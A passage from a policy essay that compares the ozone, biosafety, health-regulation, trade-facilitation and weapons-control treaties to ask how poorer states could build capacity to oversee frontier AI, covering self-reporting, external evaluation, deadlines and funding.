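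Global averages don't show where emissions come from, so in 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air from China when the wind is right. They traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for roughly half of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any suitable station. Undercover investigators had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The parties asked for an expert inquiry, which TEAP (2019) completed that September, and Chinese authorities stepped up inspections. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

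China had a large environmental administration and had received large sums from the Fund, so a lack of staff or aid does not explain the episode. Its national reports may even have been honest, since officials can report only the production they know about. The local authorities had either not found the plants or not closed them.

There is a similar unexplained gap for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Measurements imply emissions between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes a year higher than reports and industry estimates can explain, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Nobody has identified the source. Outside measurement can show that reports are wrong long before it shows whose are wrong. In 2026 the Fund set aside US$9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve monitoring in poorly covered regions.

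### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A limited number of chemical companies | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China, though anyone can copy a model whose developer has published it |
| Border checks | Customs can weigh cylinders | Users reach models over the internet; only chips and other hardware pass through customs |
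| Unit of measurement | The ODP-tonne | No agreed unit of risk |
| Substitutes | Other gases do the same job | No accepted safe replacement for a model with dangerous abilities |
| Pressure to join | No trade with outsiders | No treaty with a trade ban |
| Money | A permanent fund that pays for offices | No fund under the Council of Europe's treaty |
| Outside measurement | Air samples that no government controls | Tests that usually depend on the developer's cooperation |

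Governments could change the conditions in the money and trade rows by agreement. A trade ban would work only if the United States and China took part, because they supply frontier AI as the CFC-producing countries supplied the chemicals for refrigeration. Funding would be easier to arrange. At the ozone rate of US$60,000 a year, an AI contact office in each of the 144 countries that the Multilateral Fund supports would cost less than US$9 million annually. Whether an AI fund should follow the Multilateral Fund's design is a separate question.

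For that price a state would get two or three administrators, who could keep a register of the AI systems that ministries buy, monitor an inbox for incident reports and file a yearly return. Australia's Medicare breach shows that the inbox alone would be worth having. The administrators could not judge whether a model was dangerous. The Maldives never had to judge CFCs, because atmospheric scientists had done so for every country at once, and their answer stayed the same from year to year. For AI, somebody has to repeat the work with each new model, and an office that cannot do it must rely on someone else's tests.

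The lack of outside measurement is harder to make up for. Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them. They had no equivalent of the stations in South Korea and Japan to detect it if the company had kept quiet. Logs on the victim's own computers can reveal an intrusion, but not what a developer's models are doing elsewhere. An AI treaty that copied the ozone regime's yearly reports without finding some other check would therefore rely more on developers' honesty than the ozone treaty did, at least for CFC-11.

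## The Cartagena Protocol: biosafety laws without biosafety staff

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000, covers trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds for crops genetically modified to resist insects. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it leaves each importing state to judge whether a product is safe. Most importing states did not help develop the products they have to assess. The protocol belongs to a broader treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and had 173 parties in early 2026, by the CBD secretariat's count. The United States, a leading developer and exporter of these crops, is not a party.

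### From notification to decision

The full procedure applies to organisms that will enter the environment, such as seed for planting. Suppose a company wants to sell modified maize seed to farmers in a country that has never imported it. The *Cartagena Protocol* (2000) requires the exporting state to notify the importing state's competent authority in writing, or to make the company do so, before the first shipment. The notification describes the plant, the genetic change and the intended use. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge it.

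The next step is the risk assessment. Assessors identify any new traits that could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be where farmers will grow the crop. They compare the result with the risks of the unmodified plant. The importing government must ensure that the assessment is done, but it can require the exporter to do the work and the notifier to pay for it.

The importing state must announce its decision within 270 days of receiving the notification. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, which pauses the 270-day period, or extend the deadline by a stated period.

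If the state misses the deadline, its silence does not count as consent, so the seed may not legally enter. An importing state can waive this protection in advance by telling the notifier that the shipment can proceed without written consent after at least 90 days, according to Article 10 on the CBD's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* page.

Crops for food, animal feed or processing follow a simpler route. A party that approves such a crop for use at home, and might export it, must tell the other parties within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, a website where governments post their laws, decisions and summaries of risk assessments. Importing states can then apply their own laws. A developing country without a suitable law can declare that it will assess the risks of first imports and decide on them within 270 days. If it does not announce a decision, it has neither consented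 nor refused. The importer therefore has to check the website and act on what it finds, without being notified directly.

### Drafts for 123 countries

Few developing countries had anyone to run this procedure in 2000. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, provided US$33.9 million to help them prepare, and UNEP ran the project from 2001. Each government was to draft a national biosafety framework covering policy, legal rules, the handling of applications, monitoring and public participation. *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) reports that the project aimed for 100 frameworks and produced 123. UNEP reported that it also trained officials in 112 countries to use the Clearing-House, in a separate project for which the GEF approved US$14.9 million.

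The target was easier to reach because the project had narrowed it. Watts (2017), in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, cites an earlier GEF evaluation that found the project had come to aim only for finished drafts, not working systems. Many of the drafts were usable. Risoli and Niggebrügge scored 37 of them and rated 23 at least moderately satisfactory.

Far fewer led to a working system. The evaluators estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of the countries made steady progress in putting their frameworks into practice, and that a similar share took no significant steps. The rest had some parts, such as a law or a competent authority, but lacked others, such as regulations or procedures. The evaluators did not check whether each of the 123 drafts became law. Of the 37 countries they sampled, 11 reported that their legal framework was fully in place and 15 that it was partly in place.

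The parties' own reports to the treaty secretariat give a wider picture, but a rosier one because they include rich countries and nobody audits the answers. The table uses figures from the CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020). The first two rows cover all 171 parties at the time, and the others cover only parties that answered both this round of questions and an earlier one.

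| What the party had done | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named a national contact for the treaty | 168 | 98% |
| Named a competent authority | 152 | 89% |
| Employed permanent biosafety staff | 87 | 94% |
| Judged the number of staff adequate | Not stated | 47% |
| Set up a mechanism to fund the work from its budget | 53 | 58% |
| Put all necessary legal and other measures in place | 51 | 55% |
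| Taken a decision on importing an organism for release in that reporting period | 15 | 19% |

Every party in the group of Western European and similar states reported complete legal measures, compared with 30 per cent of parties in Africa and 8 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean.

In a 2022 decision published by the CBD, the parties welcomed that almost all of them had permanent staff as progress towards "functional administrative arrangements". However, a government can truthfully report permanent staff if it employs one official. When governments were asked whether they had enough staff, the share answering yes was half as large.

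It is harder to say how many states have ever taken a decision under the procedure. Risoli and Niggebrügge found that only 28 of the 147 parties eligible for GEF money had posted any decision on a modified organism, though they date this count to both 2012 and February 2016. Ten countries, including Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, accounted for 93 per cent of the 1,426 decisions, which left the other 18 with about six each. The Clearing-House also lists decisions on food and feed, which inflates the count, but the count misses decisions that governments don't post. Burkina Faso had not posted its approval of modified cotton, though farmers there were growing it on more than 450,000 hectares.

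Enforcement was weak too. The rule on silence protects a country only if it can tell modified seed from ordinary seed, and only 14 of the 37 sampled countries could do so in a certified laboratory. Bhutan struggled to buy laboratory supplies because its orders were too small to interest any company.

### Kenya and Tunisia

Kenya and Tunisia were both among the 18 countries that drew up biosafety plans in a pilot project before the Cartagena Protocol existed, according to Julian Kinderlerer's *Evaluation Report* on the pilot.

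Kenya took almost ten years to turn its plans into a law, passed in 2009. The law created a National Biosafety Authority, which approved a modified maize for release in January 2016. When the UNEP project's evaluators visited that year, the authority's officials admitted that they could not produce better risk assessments than those they received from applicants and foreign regulators, and they had not yet posted the maize decision on the Clearing-House. The authority was still operating in October 2026, when its chairman called for a stronger African voice at a UN biodiversity conference (KBC, *NBA reaffirms commitment to biosafety, environmental protection*, 2026).

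Kenya's system works in the sense that an applicant gets an answer from a body with legal powers. But the authority doesn't always make the final decision. Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in 2012 and did not lift the ban until 2022.

Tunisia received a second round of outside help from 2006 to 2014, through a project that was supposed to give it a functional biosafety system, according to UN Environment's *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP GEF Project*. In 2026, twelve years after the project ended, Tunisia still lacked the legal measures that the treaty requires. Its officials explained their progress and difficulties to the treaty's Compliance Committee in an online meeting that June. The committee accepted that technical staff can help draft a law but cannot make politicians adopt it, according to the CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena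 Protocol* (2026). Political upheaval may have contributed to the delay, since Tunisia had a revolution in 2011 and its president suspended parliament in 2021.

Tunisia's situation is common. The committee was following 18 countries, including Botswana and Barbados, that had plans to put missing legal measures in place, and eight more had not sent it a plan. A few of the 26 had recently reported progress. Another seven parties, including Chad, Gabon and Solomon Islands, claimed to have partial measures but had posted either nothing or only the draft framework from the UNEP project.

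### Why the drafts stalled

The short funding period is an obvious possible explanation. Planners gave each country 18 months, although the GEF's evaluators later thought the average country would need 28 to 30. Sampled countries spent an average of US$137,000 each. Ozone offices, by contrast, have received grants for three decades. Only 11 of the 37 sampled countries said they had a mechanism to fund the work from their own budgets after the project.

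But money explains little of the variation. Watts reports no correlation between what a country spent and the quality of its framework. Bangladesh, Ghana, the Philippines and other countries began implementing their frameworks without a follow-up project from UNEP or before one began, though some had other donors. Liberia had a follow-up project from 2011 to 2017 (Risoli 2018, *Terminal Evaluation of the UN Environment Project*), but in June 2026 the committee was still asking Liberia when it expected to pass its law. Longer projects alone would probably not have closed the gap. Permanent grants might have done more, because they would have kept an official in post until a government was ready to act.

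Many offices also had no cases to decide, as only 13 of the 37 sampled countries had ever received an application to release a modified organism. Evaluators in Mongolia found that risk assessment remained theoretical for officials who had never handled a real case, and those in Mauritius warned that people were losing the skills they had learned. A country without applicants may be right to fund only a minimal office. But a lack of regulation can also cause the lack of applications, since a seed company has little reason to apply where no law sets out how officials should decide.

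Disputes over genetic modification held up laws in several countries. Environment and agriculture ministries can take opposite sides, as can commercial farmers and smallholders. Laos worked on its law from 2004 to 2014. Senegal passed one in 2009 but then had to start revising it, partly because it did not allow any use of the technology. Under the treaty's rule on silence, modified seed legally stays out if nobody decides. A stalemate therefore favors opponents of modified crops, and a government that doesn't want them can keep them out without building a regulator.

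Exporters and campaigners add to the pressure on biosafety authorities. Many authorities told the UNEP project's evaluators that companies and campaign groups influenced politicians, farmers and consumers more effectively than the authorities did. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly officials' impressions, and it is hard to show that lobbying, rather than ordinary slowness, stopped a particular law.

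The Compliance Committee's experience helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The parties formally cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for failing to file reports, in a decision published by the CBD, and the GEF offered money for the work. Belize and Libya then filed their reports, but Papua New Guinea had not by June 2026. The committee saw only limited progress on missing laws, despite years of letters and meetings and some financial support. Officials can file a report in response to a caution and a small grant, but passing a law requires the support of ministers and parliament. This suggests that politics is the main obstacle to legislation, although the committee also considered the financial support too small and asked for more.

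Politics is a weaker explanation for staff shortages. A country that has passed a biosafety law has already settled at least part of the political argument, and many such countries still report having too few staff.

### Borrowing another country's assessment

Countries with few assessors already use work done elsewhere. Every Clearing-House risk assessment in the evaluators' sample drew on the applicant's technical file, earlier assessments and decisions abroad, or both. Officials in Honduras and Kenya said they could not do better, and the evaluators thought this was plainly true.

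Some of the evidence is equally valid in every country. If a new protein in the maize is poisonous, it is poisonous everywhere, so a small state would learn very little from repeating the laboratory tests, which are expensive.

The objection is that a crop's effects also depend on where it grows. Maize can cross with wild relatives in Mexico, where it originated, but has none in most of Africa. In Laos, evaluators reported concern that genes from modified rice could spread to valuable traditional varieties. Social conditions also matter, because farmers who save and exchange seed will spread a new variety in ways that a company's file from another country may not cover. As early as 2000, ministers noted, in a passage Watts quotes, that countries may have "very different climatic, social and economic conditions".

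In line with this objection, the treaty requires assessors to consider the environment that will receive the organism, but nobody knows how often they do. In January 2020 the Clearing-House held 2,055 risk assessments for 2,134 decisions, a ratio of 96 per cent, up from 79 per cent in 2012. The ratio includes every assessment, whether copied from another continent or carefully done locally. The CBD secretariat had no data on how many of the assessment summaries met the treaty's standard.

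Foreign approvals can also look like more evidence than they are. If five regulators approved a seed after reading the same company's file, a sixth that accepts their approvals is still relying on only one company's data.

Kinderlerer, whom Risoli and Niggebrügge quote, says a government can either assess the applicant's data itself or audit the assessment the applicant provides, but needs some scientific oversight in both cases. An auditor could accept foreign results on toxicity and concentrate on a short list of local questions, such as which related plants grow nearby and whether farmers save seed. A few good biologists could probably do that without a large laboratory.

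Neighbouring countries with similar climates could share biologists. Nigeria, Ghana and Liberia planned to work together on risk assessment. But only six of the 37 sampled countries reported any bilateral or regional agreement on biosafety. Governments worried about losing control of joint projects, and neighbours often disagree about whether they want genetically modified crops.

### Judging a model built elsewhere

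A ministry that has to judge a foreign AI model is in much the same position as the biosafety office in Honduras. The developer has the data and the specialists, and the ministry has at best a file to read. Some test results would hold anywhere, such as a finding that the model can write working malicious code. But a test in English is weak evidence of whether the model gives safe medical advice in Kinyarwanda, so a state that relied on foreign tests would still have to answer some local questions itself.

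The Cartagena procedure would be harder to copy for AI. It begins with a notification, which gives the importing state a named company, a file and a deadline. No AI treaty requires a developer to notify the countries where people will use its model. Seed normally has to go through customs, but an AI service can reach phones across a country on the day of its release.

If a biosafety office fails to answer an application, the law keeps the genetically modified seed out of the country, whereas people are already using an AI model even if the AI office never responds. A parliament could write the biosafety rule into an AI law, but enforcing it would mean blocking a popular service, which few small governments would find easy or wise. A 270-day review would also be too slow for many models, which developers can update several times in nine months.

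Governments do have a chance to check the AI systems they buy themselves. Ghana's review of public AI purchases, for instance, lets officials ask questions before the state pays. Such a review could borrow the protocol's rule on costs. The ministry would choose an independent assessor, and the supplier would pay.

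## Fixed and self-chosen deadlines: the health regulations and the trade facilitation agreement

The Cartagena Protocol gives an importing state 270 days to decide on a new seed, but sets no deadline for employing someone able to make that decision. Two other agreements did set deadlines for building capacity. The International Health Regulations (2005), which require states to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, set the same deadline for every state. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which is meant to speed up customs procedures, lets each developing country choose its own dates.

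### One date for every state

The health regulations took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 states, including every member of the World Health Organization (WHO). Each state must be able to notice an unusual cluster of illness, assess it, report it to WHO and respond. It needs these abilities, known as core capacities, in villages as well as in the capital, and at designated airports, ports and border crossings. WHO's monitoring questionnaire divided the work into 13 parts, including surveillance, laboratories, trained staff and readiness for chemical and radiation accidents.

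States had five years to prepare, until June 2012. A government that was not ready could ask for two more years and, in exceptional circumstances, for another two, until June 2016. The figures below come from three WHO sources: a committee's advice on second extensions, in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015); a later committee's review of the Ebola epidemic, in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016); and an August 2014 count by WHO's European office. The August 2014 count covers 195 states, and the other two sources cover 193.

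| Date | Said they met the requirements | Sought more time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 118 | 33 |
| August 2014 | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| November 2014 | 64 | 81 | 48 |
| November 2015 | 65 | 84 | 44 |

Seven months before the last extensions ran out, about a third of states said they met the requirements. Most of the states whose status changed late had gone from not reporting to asking for more time. Between August and November 2014, the number of states that had not reported fell by 17, but only two more said they met the requirements. Over the following year, despite the Ebola epidemic, just one more did. Some of the states that had not reported may have been ready, but WHO could not tell which from a missing form.

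Many governments cited exceptional circumstances, including wars, natural disasters, staff shortages and vaccination campaigns that competed for the same money. A 2014 breakdown on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, covers 79 states that asked for a second extension. Seven years after the regulations took effect, 60 of them needed more time for border posts, and 20 needed it for all 13 parts of the work. The advisory committee told WHO to grant every request, including any that arrived later, whether or not the government had an adequate plan. It also listed governments' focus on extending deadlines rather than expanding capacity among the main obstacles to progress.

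Granting the requests was reasonable because refusing them would not have helped countries build the laboratories they lacked. WHO cites an estimate that a hypothetical Southeast Asian country of 60 million people would need US$79.3 million to set up the core capacities and US$151 million to US$204 million a year to maintain them. Even the lower annual figure is about 2,500 times the minimum grant for a national ozone office. The regulations came with no fund to pay for this and no penalty for failure, so they gave poor governments no means and little reason to meet the deadline.

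### What the Ebola epidemic exposed

On 24 January 2014 the head of a rural health post in Guinea told district officials about five deaths from severe diarrhoea and vomiting. A team from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières travelled there three days later, and patient samples suggested cholera. Nobody reported or investigated the deaths that followed, and the disease reached the capital, Conakry, before the national surveillance system detected it. A laboratory in Lyon identified the virus family on 21 March, and Guinea notified WHO the next day. By then there were 49 known cases and 29 deaths. Two years later Ebola had killed more than 11,300 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

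The committee that reviewed the epidemic for WHO concluded that the regulations were sound and that states had failed to implement them. It partly blamed missing core capacities, but the three countries also lacked health workers, roads and the trust of many villagers. The committee thought a state unable to provide basic care was unlikely to invest in an outbreak alert system. A poor government could reasonably have put clinics ahead of a reporting unit.

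Governments also had a reason not to report outbreaks, since a country that reports one can expect others to close their borders to its people and goods. More than 40 countries went beyond the measures recommended for Ebola, and few justified this when asked, according to WHO's *IHR and Ebola* (2015). An independent panel concluded that fear of such restrictions had discouraged prompt reporting. Money for laboratories would not remove that fear. The review committee considered rewards for early reporting, such as technical help or insurance against the economic damage, but worried that insurance might lead some states to spend less on prevention.

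States' self-reports had given a poor picture of the gaps. By December 2014 only 78 states had returned the questionnaire WHO had sent in March. In late 2014 WHO's office for the Eastern Mediterranean arranged independent assessments of every state in its region except Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Many countries that had claimed to meet the requirements turned out to have major gaps, including in their ability to detect threats in real time and identify new pathogens quickly. WHO reported that governments welcomed the findings, especially because 90 days of financial and technical support followed. In October 2015 they agreed to set up a permanent regional commission of assessors.

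### Scores from inside and outside

WHO extended the idea to the whole world in February 2016 with the Joint External Evaluation. States must still assess themselves every year, but they can also volunteer for a visit by foreign experts. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* describes South Sudan's evaluation, which began in October 2017 when 25 people from ministries including health, justice and petroleum spent five days scoring their own country. They rated it on 48 indicators, from 1 for no capacity to 5 for lasting capacity.

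After this first stage, outside experts visit the country and produce a public report with scores and priorities. More than 100 countries, most of them low- or middle-income, had completed an evaluation by 2021, according to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*. These evaluations are milder than the audits in aviation and shipping, where a country can lose business because of a bad result.

Since the two exercises overlap in much of what they cover, researchers can compare a government's assessment of itself with that of outsiders. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) did this for 93 states that had completed both in the same year between 2016 and 2023. It matched indicators that measured the same thing and converted all scores to a 100-point scale. Self-scores were on average 13 points higher than outsiders' scores.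 The gap was widest among countries in the middle of the scale and narrower at both ends, perhaps because it is easier to tell a missing laboratory from a working one than to agree on how well a mediocre one works.

The gap also shrank over time, from 20 points in 2016 and 2017 to 6 points in 2022 and 2023. In the latest period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no statistically significant difference. This is encouraging, but with only 22 evaluations, a real difference on a single indicator could easily be missed. The researchers, who all work for WHO, which designed both exercises, credit clearer definitions for at least some of the improvement. Governments may also have marked themselves more strictly once they knew that outsiders might check. The states that volunteered in 2022 were not the same ones as in 2016, which could also explain some of the change.

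One earlier result fits the idea that outside checks made governments more careful. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, found that self-scores fell in every area between 2016 and 2017, as outside evaluations were spreading. They considered other explanations, including that funding cuts had reduced the capacities being scored.

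Countries with high levels of human development, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, had about three times the odds of a large gap. Tsai and Turbat think officials in richer countries interpreted the indicators differently from the visiting experts. Overrating is therefore not limited to weak states, and it is not always an attempt to deceive. Civil liberties made no clear difference once the researchers took development into account, although they had expected governments in freer countries to overrate themselves less because journalists and citizens could contradict them.

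### High scores and COVID-19

Closer agreement between the two scores would matter little if neither predicted how well a country handles an outbreak. According to Bishowkarma and colleagues, studies could not show a clear association between either kind of score and how countries fared against COVID-19. Many countries that ranked well on the Global Health Security Index, which uses measures from the external evaluations, struggled to control the disease.

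Results from smaller outbreaks are more favourable. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of 2010 to 2016 in which a 10 per cent higher capacity score was associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease events. *Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?* found that countries with low self-scores in 2016 had an 11 times higher risk of bad outcomes in human cases. This association held even though some governments had given themselves 100 on every item.

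Both findings can be right. Laboratories and trained investigators can stop an outbreak while it is small, but the course of a pandemic also depends on the population's age, whether people trust official advice and what their leaders decide to do. Countries with good surveillance also find more of their own cases, which makes them look worse. The earlier correlations may partly reflect wealth, since rich countries tend to have both better laboratories and less infectious disease. External evaluations seem to measure a health service's resources fairly well, but they are much less reliable for predicting how a government will use them. Rankings of countries' readiness for AI incidents are likely to have the same problem.

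### New bodies and less money

By 2016 the committee on Ebola wanted governments to maintain and test core capacities continuously, rather than treat them as a task to finish by a deadline. A country can lose a working alert system to a war or a budget cut. The member states went further in 2024, when they amended the regulations. The changes have applied to most parties since September 2025.

Before the health regulations were amended, each state already had a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The 2016 review found that the network worked well as a source of early warnings, but that many focal points lacked the staff and seniority to get other ministries to cooperate. Almost all sat within the health sector, so an outbreak that began on farms might be another department's responsibility. The amended rules therefore also require a national authority to coordinate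 implementation across the government. As with the EU's AI authorities, a state can name this authority long before giving it any power over other ministries.

The amendments also created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is supposed to identify shortfalls and help states find money for core capacities. Unlike the ozone fund, it does not pay for a permanent office in each country. A new committee of all the parties first met on 31 August 2026, nearly a year after the amendments took effect, and still had to adopt terms of reference for itself and the mechanism. In *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) complained that the draft terms did not explain how the committee would oversee the mechanism. They also objected that the committee would promote learning among governments but not review WHO's own work.

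The United States' departure left WHO with a US$600 million shortfall and forced it to cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 20 per cent, according to Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026). In May 2026 the health network Medicus Mundi International complained that WHO's report on the regulations did not make clear which core capacities had improved that year or where international money had gone.

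### Letting each country choose

The Trade Facilitation Agreement has been in force since February 2017, and 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified it by March 2026. It covers matters such as publishing customs rules online, letting importers file papers before a ship arrives, and inspecting cargo based on risk. Rich members had to apply all of it at once. It was the first WTO agreement to let developing members set their own timetables to suit their capacities, as Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) notes.

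A developing country goes through the text provision by provision and puts each one into a category:

- **Category A** is for what it can do immediately. The least developed countries, a UN group of the poorest states, had an extra year.
- **Category B** is for what it can do by itself, but only from a later date that it chooses.
- **Category C** is for what it can do only from a later date and with outside help.

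Suppose a least developed country wants to build a single window, a website where traders submit all their paperwork once instead of visiting six agencies. It puts the single window in category C and notifies the WTO of the help it needs. It then looks for a donor, reports their agreement and sets a definite date for implementation. Least developed countries had until August 2022 to set these dates.

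A least-developed country that expects to miss a deadline must warn the WTO's trade facilitation committee at least 90 days beforehand, and its first extension is automatic if it lasts no more than three years. Other developing countries must give 120 days' notice, and their first extension is automatic only up to 18 months. The committee must approve any longer or repeated extension, and it has to consider these requests sympathetically. A government that finds a category B task harder than expected can also move it to category C.

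If the committee refuses an extension, or something unforeseen happens, the government can declare that it still lacks the capacity to carry out a category C provision. The committee must then appoint five independent experts within 60 days, who have another 120 days to examine the case and make a recommendation. Under the health regulations, WHO's advisory committee had to consider 81 requests in a two-day meeting. Five experts examining one country's customs service should be better able to tell a shortage of means from a lack of effort than that committee was.

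Other members can bring a legal complaint against a country that breaks its commitments, but only after a grace period. For the least developed countries, this period lasts eight years from the date each category B or C provision applies. Their grace period for category A ended in February 2023. Other developing countries had only two years, for category A, though they are also protected from complaints while the expert group is working and until the committee next meets to discuss its advice. A state can therefore try in good faith to comply, make mistakes and correct them before it faces a complaint.

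The agreement does not require any donor to pay a particular amount. The WTO runs an aid facility that helps governments describe their needs and find donors. If no donor comes forward, the facility can grant up to US$30,000 to prepare a project and up to US$200,000 to carry one out. That could pay for a legal adviser or a training course, but not for a national computer system. ABS News Service's *WTO Members Begin Preparations for 2026 Trade Facilitation Review* (2025) reports that groups of African and other poorer members presented a plan in December 2025 to make the facility's finances more stable. Support for these reforms has fallen over the past five years, according to *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

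### Congo's promises come due

The WTO publishes a "rate of implementation commitments" for each member. In March 2026 the rate was 87.4 per cent for the whole membership and 83.7 per cent for developing and least developed countries combined, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162 out of 166* (2026). tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* reported an early count of 59.1 per cent for developing countries and 21.6 per cent for the least developed.

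The schedule of the country the WTO lists as Congo shows how these numbers grow. As of 2024, the country had put 22.7 per cent of the provisions in category A, 50.8 per cent in B and 26.5 per cent in C, and it expected to implement them all by December 2026. The table gives the share of all provisions whose date had arrived, using the WTO's 2024 and 2026 figures for Congo and its 2026 figures for Uganda, one of the least developed countries.

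| | Congo, 2024 | Congo, 2026 | Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 22.7% | 22.7% | 8.4% |
| Category B | 25.2% | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| Category C | 0% | 12.6% | 36.6% |
| Total due | 47.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Still to come | 52.1% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Last date | December 2026 | June 2027 | July 2026 |

Congo kept almost to its timetable for the tasks it had said it could manage alone, but was slower with the category C provisions, for which it needed help. About half of these had come due by 2026, and the final dates had moved back six months, well within the automatic extension. Uganda began with far fewer provisions in category A and asked for help with about 44 per cent of the total, yet its schedule was further along. A modest first promise is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a country's commitments will come due.

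Neither column shows that customs officers changed anything. The WTO takes its data only from members' notifications, and a provision counts toward the rate once its date arrives. The rate would go up on that date even if nobody in Brazzaville or Kampala did any work, unless the government had asked for more time.

UNCTAD compared the published rates with assessments of what 26 developing and least developed countries had done. The assessments gave a different level of implementation for 89 per cent of commitments, and in 77 per cent of cases countries had done less than they had notified. UNCTAD offers governments advice and tools for these reforms, so it has some interest in showing that more remains to be done. Its percentages also do not show how far countries fell short. Even so, shortfalls were common enough that the 83.7 per cent reflects what countries have legally promised more than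 what they have put into practice at the border.

A broader UN survey of 160 economies also gives lower figures than the WTO's. UNCTAD's *Trade facilitation* puts average implementation at 72 per cent worldwide, and between 56 and 68 per cent for the least developed, landlocked and small island states. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the survey includes digital and sustainability measures that the agreement does not require. Rich countries, which had to apply the whole agreement from the first day, scored only 86 per cent.

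### Do self-chosen dates invite delay?

A government that sets its own deadline can choose a distant one. One member's category C dates in the WTO's database run to December 2040, almost 24 years after the agreement took effect. According to the WTO, one of the least developed countries had reached 58.8 per cent implementation in 2026 and planned to finish in December 2029. Category C also gives a reluctant government a respectable excuse, since it can always say that it has not found a suitable donor. In 2026, members were discussing difficulties with this category as part of a review of the agreement.

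Most commitments have come due sooner, however. Developing countries chose deadlines later than March 2026, nine years after the trade agreement took effect, for only about a sixth of their commitments. Under the health regulations, which set a supposedly firm common deadline, a third of states said they were ready after eight years. This comparison favors the trade agreement, because its figure counts deadlines that have arrived, while the figure for the health regulations counts countries that say they have finished everything. But it does not support the idea that a common deadline makes governments act faster.

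Defenders of self-chosen dates can also argue that the fixed date discouraged accurate reporting. Many health ministries that were nowhere near ready in 2012 claimed to be ready or said nothing instead of asking for an extension. Under the trade facilitation agreement, Congo could admit from the beginning that it needed help with a quarter of the agreement, and donors could see which parts. An extension request for all 13 parts of the health regulations gave donors much less information.

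UNCTAD's findings weaken this defence. Countries that had chosen their own dates still overstated their progress, or at least let the WTO's database show more progress than they had made. Choosing the date seems to make a government more candid about what it cannot do yet, but not about whether it has met the commitment when the date comes. The health regulations have the more useful record on that second point, since the gap between self-scores and outside scores narrowed after external evaluations began. This happened without any deadline, although the evidence does not establish that the evaluations were the cause.

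Another reason not to give the dates too much credit is that customs reform has more visible benefits than disease surveillance. Goods move faster, traders are grateful and the treasury may collect more duty, whereas few people hear about the outbreaks that a good alert system contains. A trade ministry can also build a website on its own, while disease surveillance depends on working hospitals. The trade agreement might still have made faster progress if the two agreements had swapped their methods of setting deadlines.

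Most AI oversight is more like disease surveillance in this respect, because voters rarely notice the accidents that inspectors prevent. The cheap tasks don't need a self-chosen date. Almost any country could open an office to answer incident reports within a year, though the EU's experience suggests that governments can miss a fixed date even for naming an authority when missing it has few consequences. Self-chosen dates make more sense for expensive work such as testing models, but they would need a limit. A single window that opens in 2040 will still be useful to traders, but a government that plans to test AI models itself from 2040 will have to rely on somebody else's tests until then, and should probably be arranging that now.

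## Weapons controls in states with little to control

The trade facilitation agreement gives poorer states more time to meet the same duties as other states. Rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons use two other designs. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gives every state the same duties, whether or not it has a nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, scales its demands, exempting states with very little material from most of them. Dozens of small countries are subject to both the resolution and the IAEA's rules.

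### A law made by the Security Council

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member without any government signing or ratifying anything. Every state must prohibit private persons from making, acquiring, moving or financing such weapons. It must also account for and protect dangerous materials, police its borders, and control both exports and goods that pass through its ports. The Council "decides" that states shall do all this but only "calls upon" them to report within six months, so a government that hasn't passed the required laws is in clearer breach than one that hasn't sent a report.

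Much of this applies even to an island without a laboratory. A crate of corrosion-resistant pumps might change ships there on its way to another continent, and the pumps could be used in a fertiliser factory or a chemical weapons plant. To stop a shipment meant for weapons, the island needs a list of controlled goods, a licensing office, a customs officer who can recognise the pumps and a court that can punish the shipper.

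According to the Acronym Institute, President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, arguing that "proliferators will use any route or channel that is open to them". If Bush was right, a state with nothing to steal still matters, because smugglers will look for the port with the weakest controls.

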